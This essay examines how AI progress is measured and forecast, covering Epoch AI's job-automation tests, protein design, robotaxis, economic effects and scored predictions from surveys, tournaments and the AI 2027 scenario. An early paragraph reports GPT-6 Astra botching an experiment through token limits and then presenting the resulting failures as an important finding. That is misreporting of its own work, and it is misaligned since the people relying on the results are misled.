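Epoch AI tried to automate its own jobs, holding AI models to the standards it sets for its staff. In October, it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. In November, Hong reported that the newer Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, though the two roughly tie on the ECI. None of the six models tested in that round met the staff standard on any task.

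The mistakes were often errors of judgment. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other AI models in October's round. Astra gave the models too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer, and it then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Claude Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch AI's style. In November, models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

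If Fable 5.2 had a 41.3% chance of success on each of 11 independent tasks, it would fail all of them only about 0.3% of the time. Bad luck is therefore unlikely to explain the difference between the two tests.

Much of the difference comes from the standard. The Remote Labor Index tests whether the AI's work as a whole is at least as good as one freelancer's, while Epoch AI requires the output to meet every requirement for a staff member. In November, two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would, but fell short of the staff standard. A model can also score 82% and fully complete almost no tasks. If a task has ten independent requirements and a model has an 82% chance of meeting each, it meets all ten only 14% of the time. With a 65% chance, it meets all ten about 1% of the time.

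Another benchmark, AA-Briefcase, shows how much a strict scoring rule lowers the result. Models work on simulated projects that would take weeks, with thousands of messages, transcripts and data files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Claude Fable 5 met every requirement on 3% of the 91 tasks. The same model had scored 16.1% on the Remote Labor Index.

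The jobs differ too. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the index's projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score would not mean that AI can do a whole profession. A freelancer's client has already decided what to make and collected the files, whereas Epoch AI's staff have to gather much of the context themselves and decide which questions are worth asking.

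Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. If it keeps removing tasks that AI has learned to do, the remaining tasks will always make AI look unable to do the job. To measure a trend, Epoch AI would have to keep the learned tasks in the score.

A strict pass mark also makes sudden jumps more likely. In the example with ten requirements, raising the chance of meeting each from 82% to 95% would raise the chance of meeting all ten from 14% to 60%. The numbers would differ in practice because real requirements are not independent. Still, a run of zeros in tests like Epoch AI's is weak evidence that AI will still be failing a year later. The Remote Labor Index was below 5% for at least six months before it rose sharply.

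### Proteins, drugs and robotaxis

Computers can help design a protein, but only a laboratory test can show whether the design works. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on 24 November 2026, OpenAI reported that its general-purpose models can design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. The proteins were meant to bind, or attach, to a particular target molecule, as many drugs do. Proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of binding to five targets. Specialised biology models helped to supply sequences and choose candidates, so the result cannot be credited to GPT-6.2 alone.

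About 11% of the protein designs bound their targets, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets*, which summarises a report in *Nature*. That rate is useful because laboratories can test many designs at once. If each design independently has an 11% chance, a batch of 20 will contain at least one that binds about 90% of the time. But binding is an early step towards a drug, which also has to reach the right part of the body, have the intended effect and be safe. Estimating a doubling time for protein design would take more than this single success rate, because later models would have to be tested on the same targets with the same help.

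Drug development is much slower. On 9 September 2026, Insilico Medicine gave the first patient a dose in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a drug for scarring of the lungs. Phase 3 is the large final test that normally comes before approval. Insilico found the drug with AI and calls this the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. In the company's announcement, the lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well, which means late 2029 or 2030.

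Rentosertib's timeline is a problem for anyone who expects the AI models of 2026 to produce approved drugs by 2028. It has already been through earlier trials and still has years to go, and a drug that a model designs today would have to go through all of those stages. Whether the trial succeeds or fails, its outcome will also be poor evidence of how well today's models design drugs, because Insilico found rentosertib with much older systems.

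The use of self-driving cars has grown unevenly. Alphabet, which owns the robotaxi company Waymo, reported more than 250,000 paid rides a week in April 2025, five times as many as a year earlier. By November 2026, 19 months later, that number had roughly doubled to more than half a million. Extrapolating the earlier fivefold annual growth would have predicted more than three million. The number of rides also depends on how many cars Waymo can build and where it may operate, so slower growth doesn't mean that its software improved more slowly.

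Waymo's safety record is good on average. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, in which its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Yet on 11 November, California barred its driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a section closed for construction and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt and no cars collided, but it paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one of them without a fix, according to Carscoops.

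Regulators imposed the ban in response to a rare kind of failure that hardly affects the number of crashes per mile, so a forecaster who looked only at that rate would have had no reason to expect it. In driving, and probably in medicine, how fast AI spreads depends on its worst mistakes as well as its usual performance.

### The effect on US output

Faster progress in AI should eventually raise economic output. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, published on 9 November 2026, the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres has so far raised US gross domestic product (GDP) by about 0.3%. This is small for what is set to be one of the largest peacetime investment booms in the country's history, because most of the money goes on imported equipment, which counts as another country's output. The gain is about 0.6% if it includes the effect of the accompanying stock market boom.

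Both figures measure the effects of spending and rising share prices, and those effects would be much the same for a while even if the data centres proved useless. A better test of AI's abilities is whether people who use it produce more. Furman calls the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large".

AI that still needs supervision should have a small effect. If AI saves a fifth of the time on tasks that make up 5% of working hours, it frees 1% of working time. Spread over three years, that gain would add about 0.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth, which economists would struggle to distinguish from ordinary year-to-year changes. The saving also shrinks if workers have to find and fix the mistakes in a result that meets 82% of the requirements.

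The small effect so far does not rule out exponential growth. If AI now adds 0.1% to output and that figure doubles every year, AI will add 0.8% after three years and 3.2% after five. A contribution that stays at 0.1% would look almost the same in the first year or two of data.

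## Expert surveys and forecasting tournaments, scored

Since 2021, several organisations have collected numerical forecasts of AI progress and later compared them with what happened. The forecasters include AI researchers, economists and superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments.

### Two early exercises

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, organised a forecasting contest with cash prizes. Forecasters predicted how well AI would do on MATH, a benchmark of contest problems on which the best model at the time scored about 7%. Their combined prediction was about 13% for June 2022 and 52% for 2025. Google's Minerva model scored 50% by the June 2022 deadline. Google published the result on the day the question resolved, so a slightly earlier deadline would have made the forecast error much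 smaller. Scores on MMLU also rose faster than forecast, while progress on recognising deliberately distorted images was slower than forecast.

The next year, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Eighty experts and 89 superforecasters made forecasts about nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and AI, and tried to change each other's minds. By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities the two groups had assigned to what happened in AI.

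| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the IMO by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The tournament ran from June to October 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, so the participants could have known about Minerva. Most still underestimated how fast progress on MATH would be.

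AI reached gold level at the IMO in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%, so their Brier scores are (1 − 0.023)² = 0.95 and (1 − 0.086)² = 0.84, where lower is better. The result should shift an observer's odds towards the experts by a factor of 3.7 (8.6/2.3), even though the two scores are similar.

If AI had failed, the superforecasters would have scored 0.0005 and the experts 0.007. The superforecasters' forecast of 2.3% could therefore beat the experts' 8.6% by about 0.007 if AI failed, but would do worse by 0.12 if AI won gold. The lower forecast had the better expected score only if the true chance of gold was below about 5.5%.

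Four questions are not many, and a single advance in language models could settle all of them. If their outcomes correlate at 0.5, they provide about as much evidence as 1.6 independent questions. But an average of 9.7% is still low enough to count against the superforecasters, at least on AI.

Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in AI and in both climate technologies, so they were more accurate about AI and less accurate about the climate technologies.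 Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Around the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked people to forecast where AI would be a year later. It recruited its 421 respondents mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. Epoch AI analysed the results together with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Some experience in AI was reported by 73% of respondents, but most of those had five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Three quarters saw a greater than 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

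The table gives all 11 questions. The starting levels include OpenAI's o3, a model that the company announced after the survey had opened.

| Question | Starting level | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems (human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, programming problems | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contest tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
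| OSWorld, computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Will OpenAI raise its risk level for cybersecurity? | Low | 60% | Yes |
| The same for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Medium | 30% | Yes |
| The same for persuasion | Medium | 40% | None (OpenAI dropped the category) |
| The same for model autonomy | Low | 65% | Yes |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
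| Americans who call computers or technological advancement the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good. On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the median forecasts were off by 10 percentage points on average, while a forecast of no change from the starting levels would have been off by 30.

The near-perfect result on FrontierMath was partly luck. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual outcome before o3 came out and about 10% above it afterwards, so the overall median fell between the two. The starting level was also misleading because it came from OpenAI's own test of o3. Epoch AI, whose tests determined the outcome, measured only about 19% for o3.

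Respondents who explained their Cybench forecasts often said that the tasks were hard, without extending the existing trend. Many also thought AI companies would avoid reporting high scores because these could suggest that their models were good at cyberattacks. On SWE-bench Verified, some respondents reasoned that companies train hard for the benchmark and that scores climb quickly once they start to rise. Epoch AI considers these arguments broadly correct and cannot fully explain why scores stopped at 81%. Errors probably affect only 5–10% of the benchmark's problems. Together, the many models Epoch AI has run have solved 87% of the problems, though no single model has solved that many.

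Forecasts of OpenAI's risk levels did slightly worse on average than answering 50% every time, which would have earned a Brier score of 0.25. The three resolved questions scored 0.16, 0.49 and 0.12, an average of 0.26. The worst score, 0.49, was on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Many respondents had argued that AI would struggle to devise new threats, but OpenAI's rules also counted meaningful help to people with only basic training, and GPT-5.2 appears to have met that condition.

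Revenue was the clearest failure among the numerical forecasts. Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By December, the companies' combined revenue was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the starting figure, and the same growth from the December figure would have given about $22 billion. The rest of the error came from underestimating growth, as many respondents extrapolated a doubling or tripling each year and revenue grew almost fivefold.

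Respondents could also give 80% intervals, ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. Across the seven numerical questions, about 77% of the intervals did contain it, close to the ideal 80%. But the share ranged from 87% on SWE-bench Verified to 58% on revenue, and seven outcomes are far too few to establish good calibration, however many people forecast each one.

AI Digest also opened a survey for 2026. Its end-of-year forecasts will test whether forecasters can repeat their good results on benchmarks in a year when AI began solving famous open problems.

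### How the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel works

The 2022 and 2025 exercises each questioned people once or over a few months. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in June 2025, surveys the same people about once a month and will continue for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's design and first three rounds, or waves.

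The panel began with 339 experts, of whom 76 were computer scientists, 76 worked in the AI industry, 68 were economists and 119 worked on AI policy. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public answer the same questions. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys, and the institute also awards prizes for accuracy and for well-argued explanations. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first surveys, and the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes.

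Each survey has five or six questions, with written rules for resolving them and figures for the current situation. For quantities, panellists usually give their 25th, 50th and 75th percentile forecasts. Murphy and colleagues can therefore separate each expert's uncertainty from disagreement among experts. Each source accounts for about half of the variation in the forecasts.

### What LEAP's forecasts have shown so far

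LEAP's best-known mathematics question was whether AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize Problem. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts took part in that round between 18 August and 15 September 2025. Their median probability that this would happen by 2040 was 60%. A quarter of them put it below 30%, and another quarter put it above 81%.

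AI settled one version of the Navier–Stokes problem less than a year after the survey closed, and helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. If either counts under the question's rules, the median forecast of 60% has a Brier score of 0.16. That score makes the panel look more accurate than it was, because the question allowed until 2040. If the 60% is spread evenly over the whole period, only about 8% of it falls before the end of November 2026. Many experts were right that AI would probably succeed but were far off on the timing.

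A coding forecast proved wrong even sooner. In late 2025, LEAP asked experts to predict the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a benchmark of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert predicted.

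The score is a crude measure, though. According to a reader's comment on the institute's post, the test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier models had each solved just one, but together they had solved three. Each extra problem raises the score by almost seven points, so a modest improvement can look large.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published on 2 June 2026, reports forecasts of the longest 80% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5 hours. The longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes. In less than three weeks, the longest horizon had risen by most of the amount the panel expected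 for the rest of the year.

The question has not yet resolved. Recent models have a 50% horizon of about a working week on METR's new suite, but their 80% horizons are much shorter. The 50% horizon was about 11 times the 80% horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 and about five times for Mythos Preview. At those ratios, a model with a 50% horizon of a working week would have an 80% horizon of about 4 to 8 hours, so the median forecasts were probably too low, by up to a factor of two.

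At the top of that range, a second forecast would also soon prove wrong. The median expert gave 2030 as the year when AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, and the median superforecaster gave 2028.

### How the panel has changed its mind

The spring survey also repeated a question from the previous summer about how important AI will be by 2040. It used a ten-level scale with credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Most people changed their forecast by one level or less, but about 15% raised it by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one level.

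The institute defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that can outperform the 90th percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If most do agree by then, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039.

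The 2050 date is therefore conditional, and the overall forecast is later. Multiplying the medians gives a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and a 20% chance by 2039. The overall probability does not reach 50% until the late 2050s. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a conditional median of 2047.

All these answers came before OpenAI disproved the unit distance conjecture on 20 May and before the much larger results of the autumn. A forecaster surprised by Mythos Preview in the last days of the survey would have had little time to reconsider.

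Two later waves asked mostly about AI's effects. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers catastrophes, cybercrime and threats to democracy. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports the tenth wave, from June and July 2026, which asked about health and wealth under different rates of AI progress. The median expert expects US life expectancy in 2100 to be 95 years if progress up to 2030 is rapid and 85 if it is slow. Only the forecast for the rate that occurs can be scored, and not until 2100. A forecast that is easier to check is that US chatbot users would, on average, want about $450 to give up AI for a month in 2026.

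### Experts, superforecasters and trend lines

Experts have a better record than superforecasters on AI progress, mainly because of the 2022 tournament. Neither group is clearly ahead in LEAP yet. In its early waves they mostly agreed, and where they differed, the experts tended to expect more progress. By spring 2026, the superforecasters had earlier median dates for both AGI and the eight-hour tasks, and they had raised their estimates of AI's importance by about twice as much as the experts had. Forecasters who have just underestimated AI should update in this way, but only new outcomes will show whether they have updated enough.

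In the 2022 tournament, individual superforecasters and experts did no better than two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change algorithm, but none that they beat the trend algorithm.

The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the 38 questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Predicting no change works well for those questions but badly for AI benchmarks, as the AI Digest results show, so the tournament's overall result is weak evidence about whether people can beat simple rules when forecasting AI.

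A trend line is a stronger baseline, but somebody has to choose which trend to extend. On LEAP's time-horizon question, for example, starting from 1.5 hours on 20 April and applying METR's long-run doubling time of seven months gives 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, exactly what the median expert predicted. METR's estimate for models since 2023, a doubling every 131 days, gives 5.8 hours. The newer trend was already public when the survey opened, so a forecaster who used it would have been much less surprised by Mythos Preview. The experts may not have extended the older trend, but their median forecast did no better than that trend would have.

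Extrapolation also fails if the starting point is wrong. The AI Digest survey used an outdated revenue figure, and LEAP had a similar problem. It told panellists that generative AI was assisting about 2% of US working hours, but a later version of the underlying study put the figure for November 2024 at about 4.1%. The median expert predicted 18% by 2030, which is nine times the original figure but 4.4 times the revised one. An expert who believed in ninefold growth should have predicted about 37%, starting from the revised figure.

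Forecasts by AI systems may soon provide another comparison. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the leading systems were about as accurate as superforecasters on its general forecasting test. If Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters were equally good, a gap as large as the one observed would appear by chance 41% of the time. But superforecasters were already excellent general forecasters in 2022, and that did not help them foresee AI progress.

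### Do the errors lean one way?

When forecasts of AI capabilities have missed, they have usually been too low. Forecasters underestimated nine results: MATH and MMLU in the 2021 contest, all four AI outcomes in the table from the 2022 tournament, and Cybench, OSWorld and LiveCodeBench Pro in the later surveys. Two forecasts were about right (RE-Bench and FrontierMath), and two were too high (SWE-bench Verified and the distorted images).

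The count overstates the evidence, because MATH and MMLU each appear twice and better language models raised most of these scores at once. Still, the misses span five years and four separate groups of forecasters, so bad luck with one new model can't explain them all. The AI Digest survey's one-year forecasts were also much closer than the tournament's two- or three-year forecasts, as one would expect if people underestimate the growth rate and the error compounds.

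Forecasters' underestimates of benchmark scores may come partly from the choice of questions, because people tend to ask about benchmarks on which scores are about to climb steeply. Forecasters who don't allow for this will guess too low even if they are right about AI in general. It would therefore be a mistake to shorten an AGI forecast in proportion to the benchmark errors.

Outside benchmarks, the direction of the errors varies. The AI Digest respondents underestimated revenue by almost half and overestimated the share of Americans most worried about technology by a factor of three. Some who predicted a share above 5% expected job losses and fears about AI safety to sharply raise public concern. They worked in or near AI, and may have assumed that other people would soon care about it as much as they did.

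### Who takes part

Most of the AI Digest respondents already followed AI closely and expected it to change the world soon, but the group's forecasts were clearly too high on only one of the five benchmarks. Respondents who expected machines to outperform people at everything by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected this later, but were about equally accurate overall. The group with later dates did slightly better, though the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.39).

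LEAP chose its experts more carefully, but few took part. Of the about 4,000 people on its main lists, 280 (7%) completed at least one survey, and the share was 3.5% among people from industry. Staff of the leading AI laboratories made up 18% of the original target group but only 8% of the experts who answered the first survey. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many worry about AI risk, made up 14% of the target group and 28% of those who answered.

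Murphy and colleagues corrected for these differences by giving more weight to answers from underrepresented groups, and their main results hardly changed. That is reassuring about the traits they measured, but weighting cannot supply information that only nonrespondents have. For example, researchers who have seen an unreleased model's scores have a large advantage on a question about next year's benchmarks, but they may be too busy to answer, or their employers may prefer that they don't.

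The number of experts who completed a survey also fell, by 23% from the first wave to the second and then by only 4% to the third. To measure changes of opinion, the institute sensibly compares only those who answered both times, but these are the people who enjoy forecasting enough to continue.

### What remains unscored

The 2022 tournament still has 134 unresolved questions, and the next group resolves in 2030. LEAP will be able to score more of its forecasts within months, when its 2026 questions resolve, but it has focused mostly on 2030, 2040 and beyond. Its organisers hope to identify the most accurate forecasters on near-term questions and then look at what those people believe about the distant future.

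We can't yet use accuracy on short-term questions to decide whose long-term forecasts to trust. In the tournament, accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with views on long-term risks, and the AI Digest survey found no reliable difference in accuracy between people who expect human-level AI early and those who expect it late. A more accurate group may emerge as more questions resolve. But predicting next year's scores and judging when AI will replace whole professions may also be different skills.

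Some of the most important questions will be hard to score even when their dates arrive. LEAP will survey its own panel to settle whether AGI exists and whether progress by 2030 has been slow, moderate or rapid. In 2025, the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose "rapid". The institute first presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, then corrected the wording. The two are different, because someone who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" thinks there is no chance that a majority will.

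For a similar question in the 2022 tournament, forecasters estimated the probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the sole judge, will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this 1% and experts 9%. If he does, their Brier scores will be 0.98 and 0.83 respectively, and the odds favouring the experts' forecasts over the superforecasters' will rise by a factor of nine.

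## Confident public predictions with dates, scored

In surveys and tournaments, many people answer the same questions, but the public hears about the future of AI mostly from a few prominent individuals, who choose what to predict and how precisely. To score their predictions by one rule, a reader needs the exact words, the date, the deadline and the outcome. The reader also needs to know whether each prediction was about a test of what AI can do, a product in use, or society, because people can be right about one and wrong about another. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in May 2026 that he and his colleagues had been "roughly right" about the technology but "pretty wrong" about its social and economic impact. He had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by then.

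### Simon, Minsky, Urmson and Hinton

Altman's admission appears on Boys Who Cried AI, an anonymous website that collects failed forecasts. The table shows scores for four older predictions from the site.

| Who and when | Claim | Deadline | Kind of claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon, 1965 | Machines will be able to do "any work a man can do" | 1985 | Ability, no test named | Wrong |
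| Marvin Minsky, 1970 (he disputed the quotation) | A machine with the general intelligence of an average person | 1973–1978 | Ability, no test named | Wrong |
| Chris Urmson, 2015 | His 11-year-old son will not need a driving licence | Late 2019 | Product in use | Wrong |
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | Deep learning will "do better than radiologists" | 2021 | Ability, no test named | Too early |

Simon, one of the founders of AI research, was wrong under any interpretation of his prediction. In 1958 he and his colleague Allen Newell had also predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39 years.

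Minsky's famous forecast comes from a 1970 *Life* magazine article by the journalist Brad Darrach, and Minsky later said that Darrach had misquoted him. Minsky's 1967 book is a safer source. He predicted in it that people would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence "within a generation". That was wrong too if a generation is 30 years, but it is far less extreme than the sentence people usually quote.

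Urmson, who led Google's self-driving programme, said his team was committed to making sure his son would not need to take a driving test. That is closer to a promise than a forecast. By 2020, the company's driverless rides were available only in parts of Phoenix.

In 2016, Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, said that people should stop training radiologists and predicted that software would read scans better than they do within five years. The website Boys Who Cried AI counts him wrong because the number of radiologists in the United States has grown, but employment figures don't measure who reads scans better. Hospitals may keep hiring radiologists even if software beats them on many scans, since radiologists also carry out procedures, advise other doctors and take legal responsibility. The forecast was still too early, because no system in 2021 could match radiologists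 across the full range of scans. The website also leaves out Hinton's remark that it might take ten years.

Of the failed predictions, Hans Moravec's is the most relevant to exponential forecasts. In 1988 the roboticist was confident that the exponential growth of computing power would lead to computers with "humanlike abilities by around 2010". Computing power grew about as he expected, but the abilities did not arrive on time. He had wrongly assumed that enough computing power would produce them.

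### Amodei on code and Musk on general AI

In March 2025, Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, which set a deadline of September 2025. He did not specify whose code he meant or what counts as writing it. *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026), a scorecard on the small website Intelligibberish, marks the forecast as failed because AI wrote just over 30% of new code at Google and 20–30% at Microsoft. The site's *AI Prediction Scorecard* (2026) gives the share of AI-assisted code as 40–50% among developers who actively use AI tools.

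Amodei was clearly wrong about the date for the software industry as a whole. He later said that the forecast had come true at Anthropic and at some companies it works with. That may well be true, but few people who heard the original forecast would have thought it covered only the heaviest users of AI. He seems to have been right about the direction, since AI was writing most of Google's production code by October 2026. Even a correct forecast would have meant a smaller time saving than it seemed to. If writing code takes 30% of a programmer's time, AI that writes 90% of the code saves at most 27% of that programmer's total time.

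Elon Musk has set several dates for AI that outperforms people. In 2020 he expected AI "vastly smarter than humans" in less than five years. In 2024 he said AI would probably be smarter than any single human "next year". When asked that May how long it would be until AGI, he also said next year, according to Intelligibberish. In January 2026 he repeated the forecast in almost the same words, but moved the deadline to the end of 2026.

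The deadlines in 2025 passed without such a system. The latest deadline is 31 December, but Musk named no test, so the outcome will be open to dispute. The best agents still forget to pick up a child from school, although AI has proved theorems that every mathematician who tried had failed to prove.

Someone who says "next year" every year will eventually be right. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance each year to an event that happens in the tenth year. The average Brier score is 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. A forecaster who said 10% every year would score 0.09, despite being very wrong in the tenth year, the one people remember.

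### What *AI 2027* projected

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) gave readers far more to check in *AI 2027*, a scenario published on 3 April 2025. It describes month by month how a fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates AI research. They based it on trend lines, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

| Date in the scenario | Projection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
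| Mid-2025 | AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified | 74.5% |
| June 2025 | The leading company is worth $500 billion | October 2025 |
| End of 2025 | Its annualised revenue is $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Early 2026 | AI makes its algorithmic progress 50% faster | Probably late |
| Mid-2026 | China starts to merge its AI companies' research | No sign of it |
| January 2027 | AI triples the pace of algorithmic progress | Open |
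| March 2027 | AI outperforms the best programmers, faster and more cheaply | Open |
| End of 2027 | AI is far beyond human ability | Open |

AI 2027 bases its date for the superhuman programmer on METR's time horizons. It assumes that the doubling time, then about four months, would keep shrinking, so that by March 2027 AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person years. In Kokotajlo and Alexander's scenario, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of this AI but makes algorithmic progress only four times as fast, because coding is only one of the bottlenecks. The speed-up reaches tenfold later in 2027, and superintelligence arrives by the end of the year.

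A note added to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* in November 2025 says that 2027 was the forecasters' modal year, the single most likely one, and that their medians were somewhat later. At the launch, Scott Alexander's *Introducing AI 2027*, in Astral Codex Ten, suggested treating the scenario as roughly the 80th percentile for speed. On that description, the forecasters gave slower progress about an 80% chance, so slower progress does not refute them. Many readers thought they were confident about 2027, an easy mistake because they had also called the scenario their "best guess".

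A detailed story is also almost certain to be wrong somewhere, since every added event lowers the chance that all of them happen. Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, said in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vague claims are more likely to come true, but that working out specific ones is valuable even if a particular one is unlikely.

### How the authors graded themselves

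In February 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimated that progress on the scenario's numerical predictions was running at about 65% of the projected speed. It compared how far each quantity had moved with how far the scenario projected it would move. The best score on SWE-bench Verified was projected to rise 13 points from 72% by mid-2025 but rose 2.5, about a fifth of the projected gain. Revenue was slightly ahead of the projection. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the speed of the AI Futures Project's central projection, but only 0.66 times the speed of the curve it had originally published, which contained an error.

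The average depends heavily on the weights. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on pace. Counting all 15 equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The forecasters considered computing power less important than capabilities, so they averaged by category instead. To their credit, they chose this method even though it gave a lower score, 58–66%.

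A critic quoted on the blog Second Thoughts objects that even 65% is too flattering. By the authors' own estimate, AI sped up research by only 17% as much as they had projected, and the rest of the average came largely from measures such as benchmark scores and data centres. The objection is serious because AI's help with research drives everything that happens in the scenario's 2027. One of the authors replied in the comments on the AI Futures Project's post that they had overestimated AI's help at the start, before METR's trial found that AI tools slowed some programmers down. AI did become more helpful during 2025, but from a lower level than they had thought, so the 17% is a fair grade for the level they predicted but arguably too harsh for the rate of improvement.

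Even a benchmark score can be open to dispute. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), a reader's review, found the SWE-bench forecast remarkably close because Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 82% in late September. The model reached that score by making several attempts, from which software picked the best one. Its ordinary score was 77.2%. The forecast also looked only a few months ahead, so being a month or two late was a relatively large error.

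The authors judged most of their qualitative predictions to be on pace, but some of these were easy to get right. They admitted that a passage about how companies train models to follow written rules was already true when they published it. A reader asked how the predictions about Agent-1, OpenBrain's advanced model of that period, could be mostly correct when no real model seemed to have its abilities yet.

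In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the pace of AI progress to between 70% and 90% of the projected speed. Part of the increase may come from a change in method, since the project removed its predictions for mid-2025 benchmarks, including a big miss on SWE-bench. It also removed its late-2025 predictions about computing power, most of which had been on pace, so the net effect is unclear. The project called its section on China a miss. Its largest error was predicting a rise in public concern, which did not appear in the survey it had chosen as a measure, though it now doubts that the survey was a good one.

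### The one-year tracker

A consultant in Hamburg with no connection to the authors has tracked 53 predictions from the scenario. After about a year, *AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality* (2026) listed 14 as confirmed, 3 as ahead of schedule and 10 as on track, a total of 27, or 51%. Another 4 were behind, 13 were "emerging" and 9 were not yet testable.

That total includes predictions that are only on track and could still fail. Only the 14 confirmed predictions (26%) have clearly come true. The tracker also has no status for failed predictions, so its worst grade is "behind". Only four predictions have that grade, but the tracker's author writes that most of the capability predictions are running late, so some of the late ones must be in other categories.

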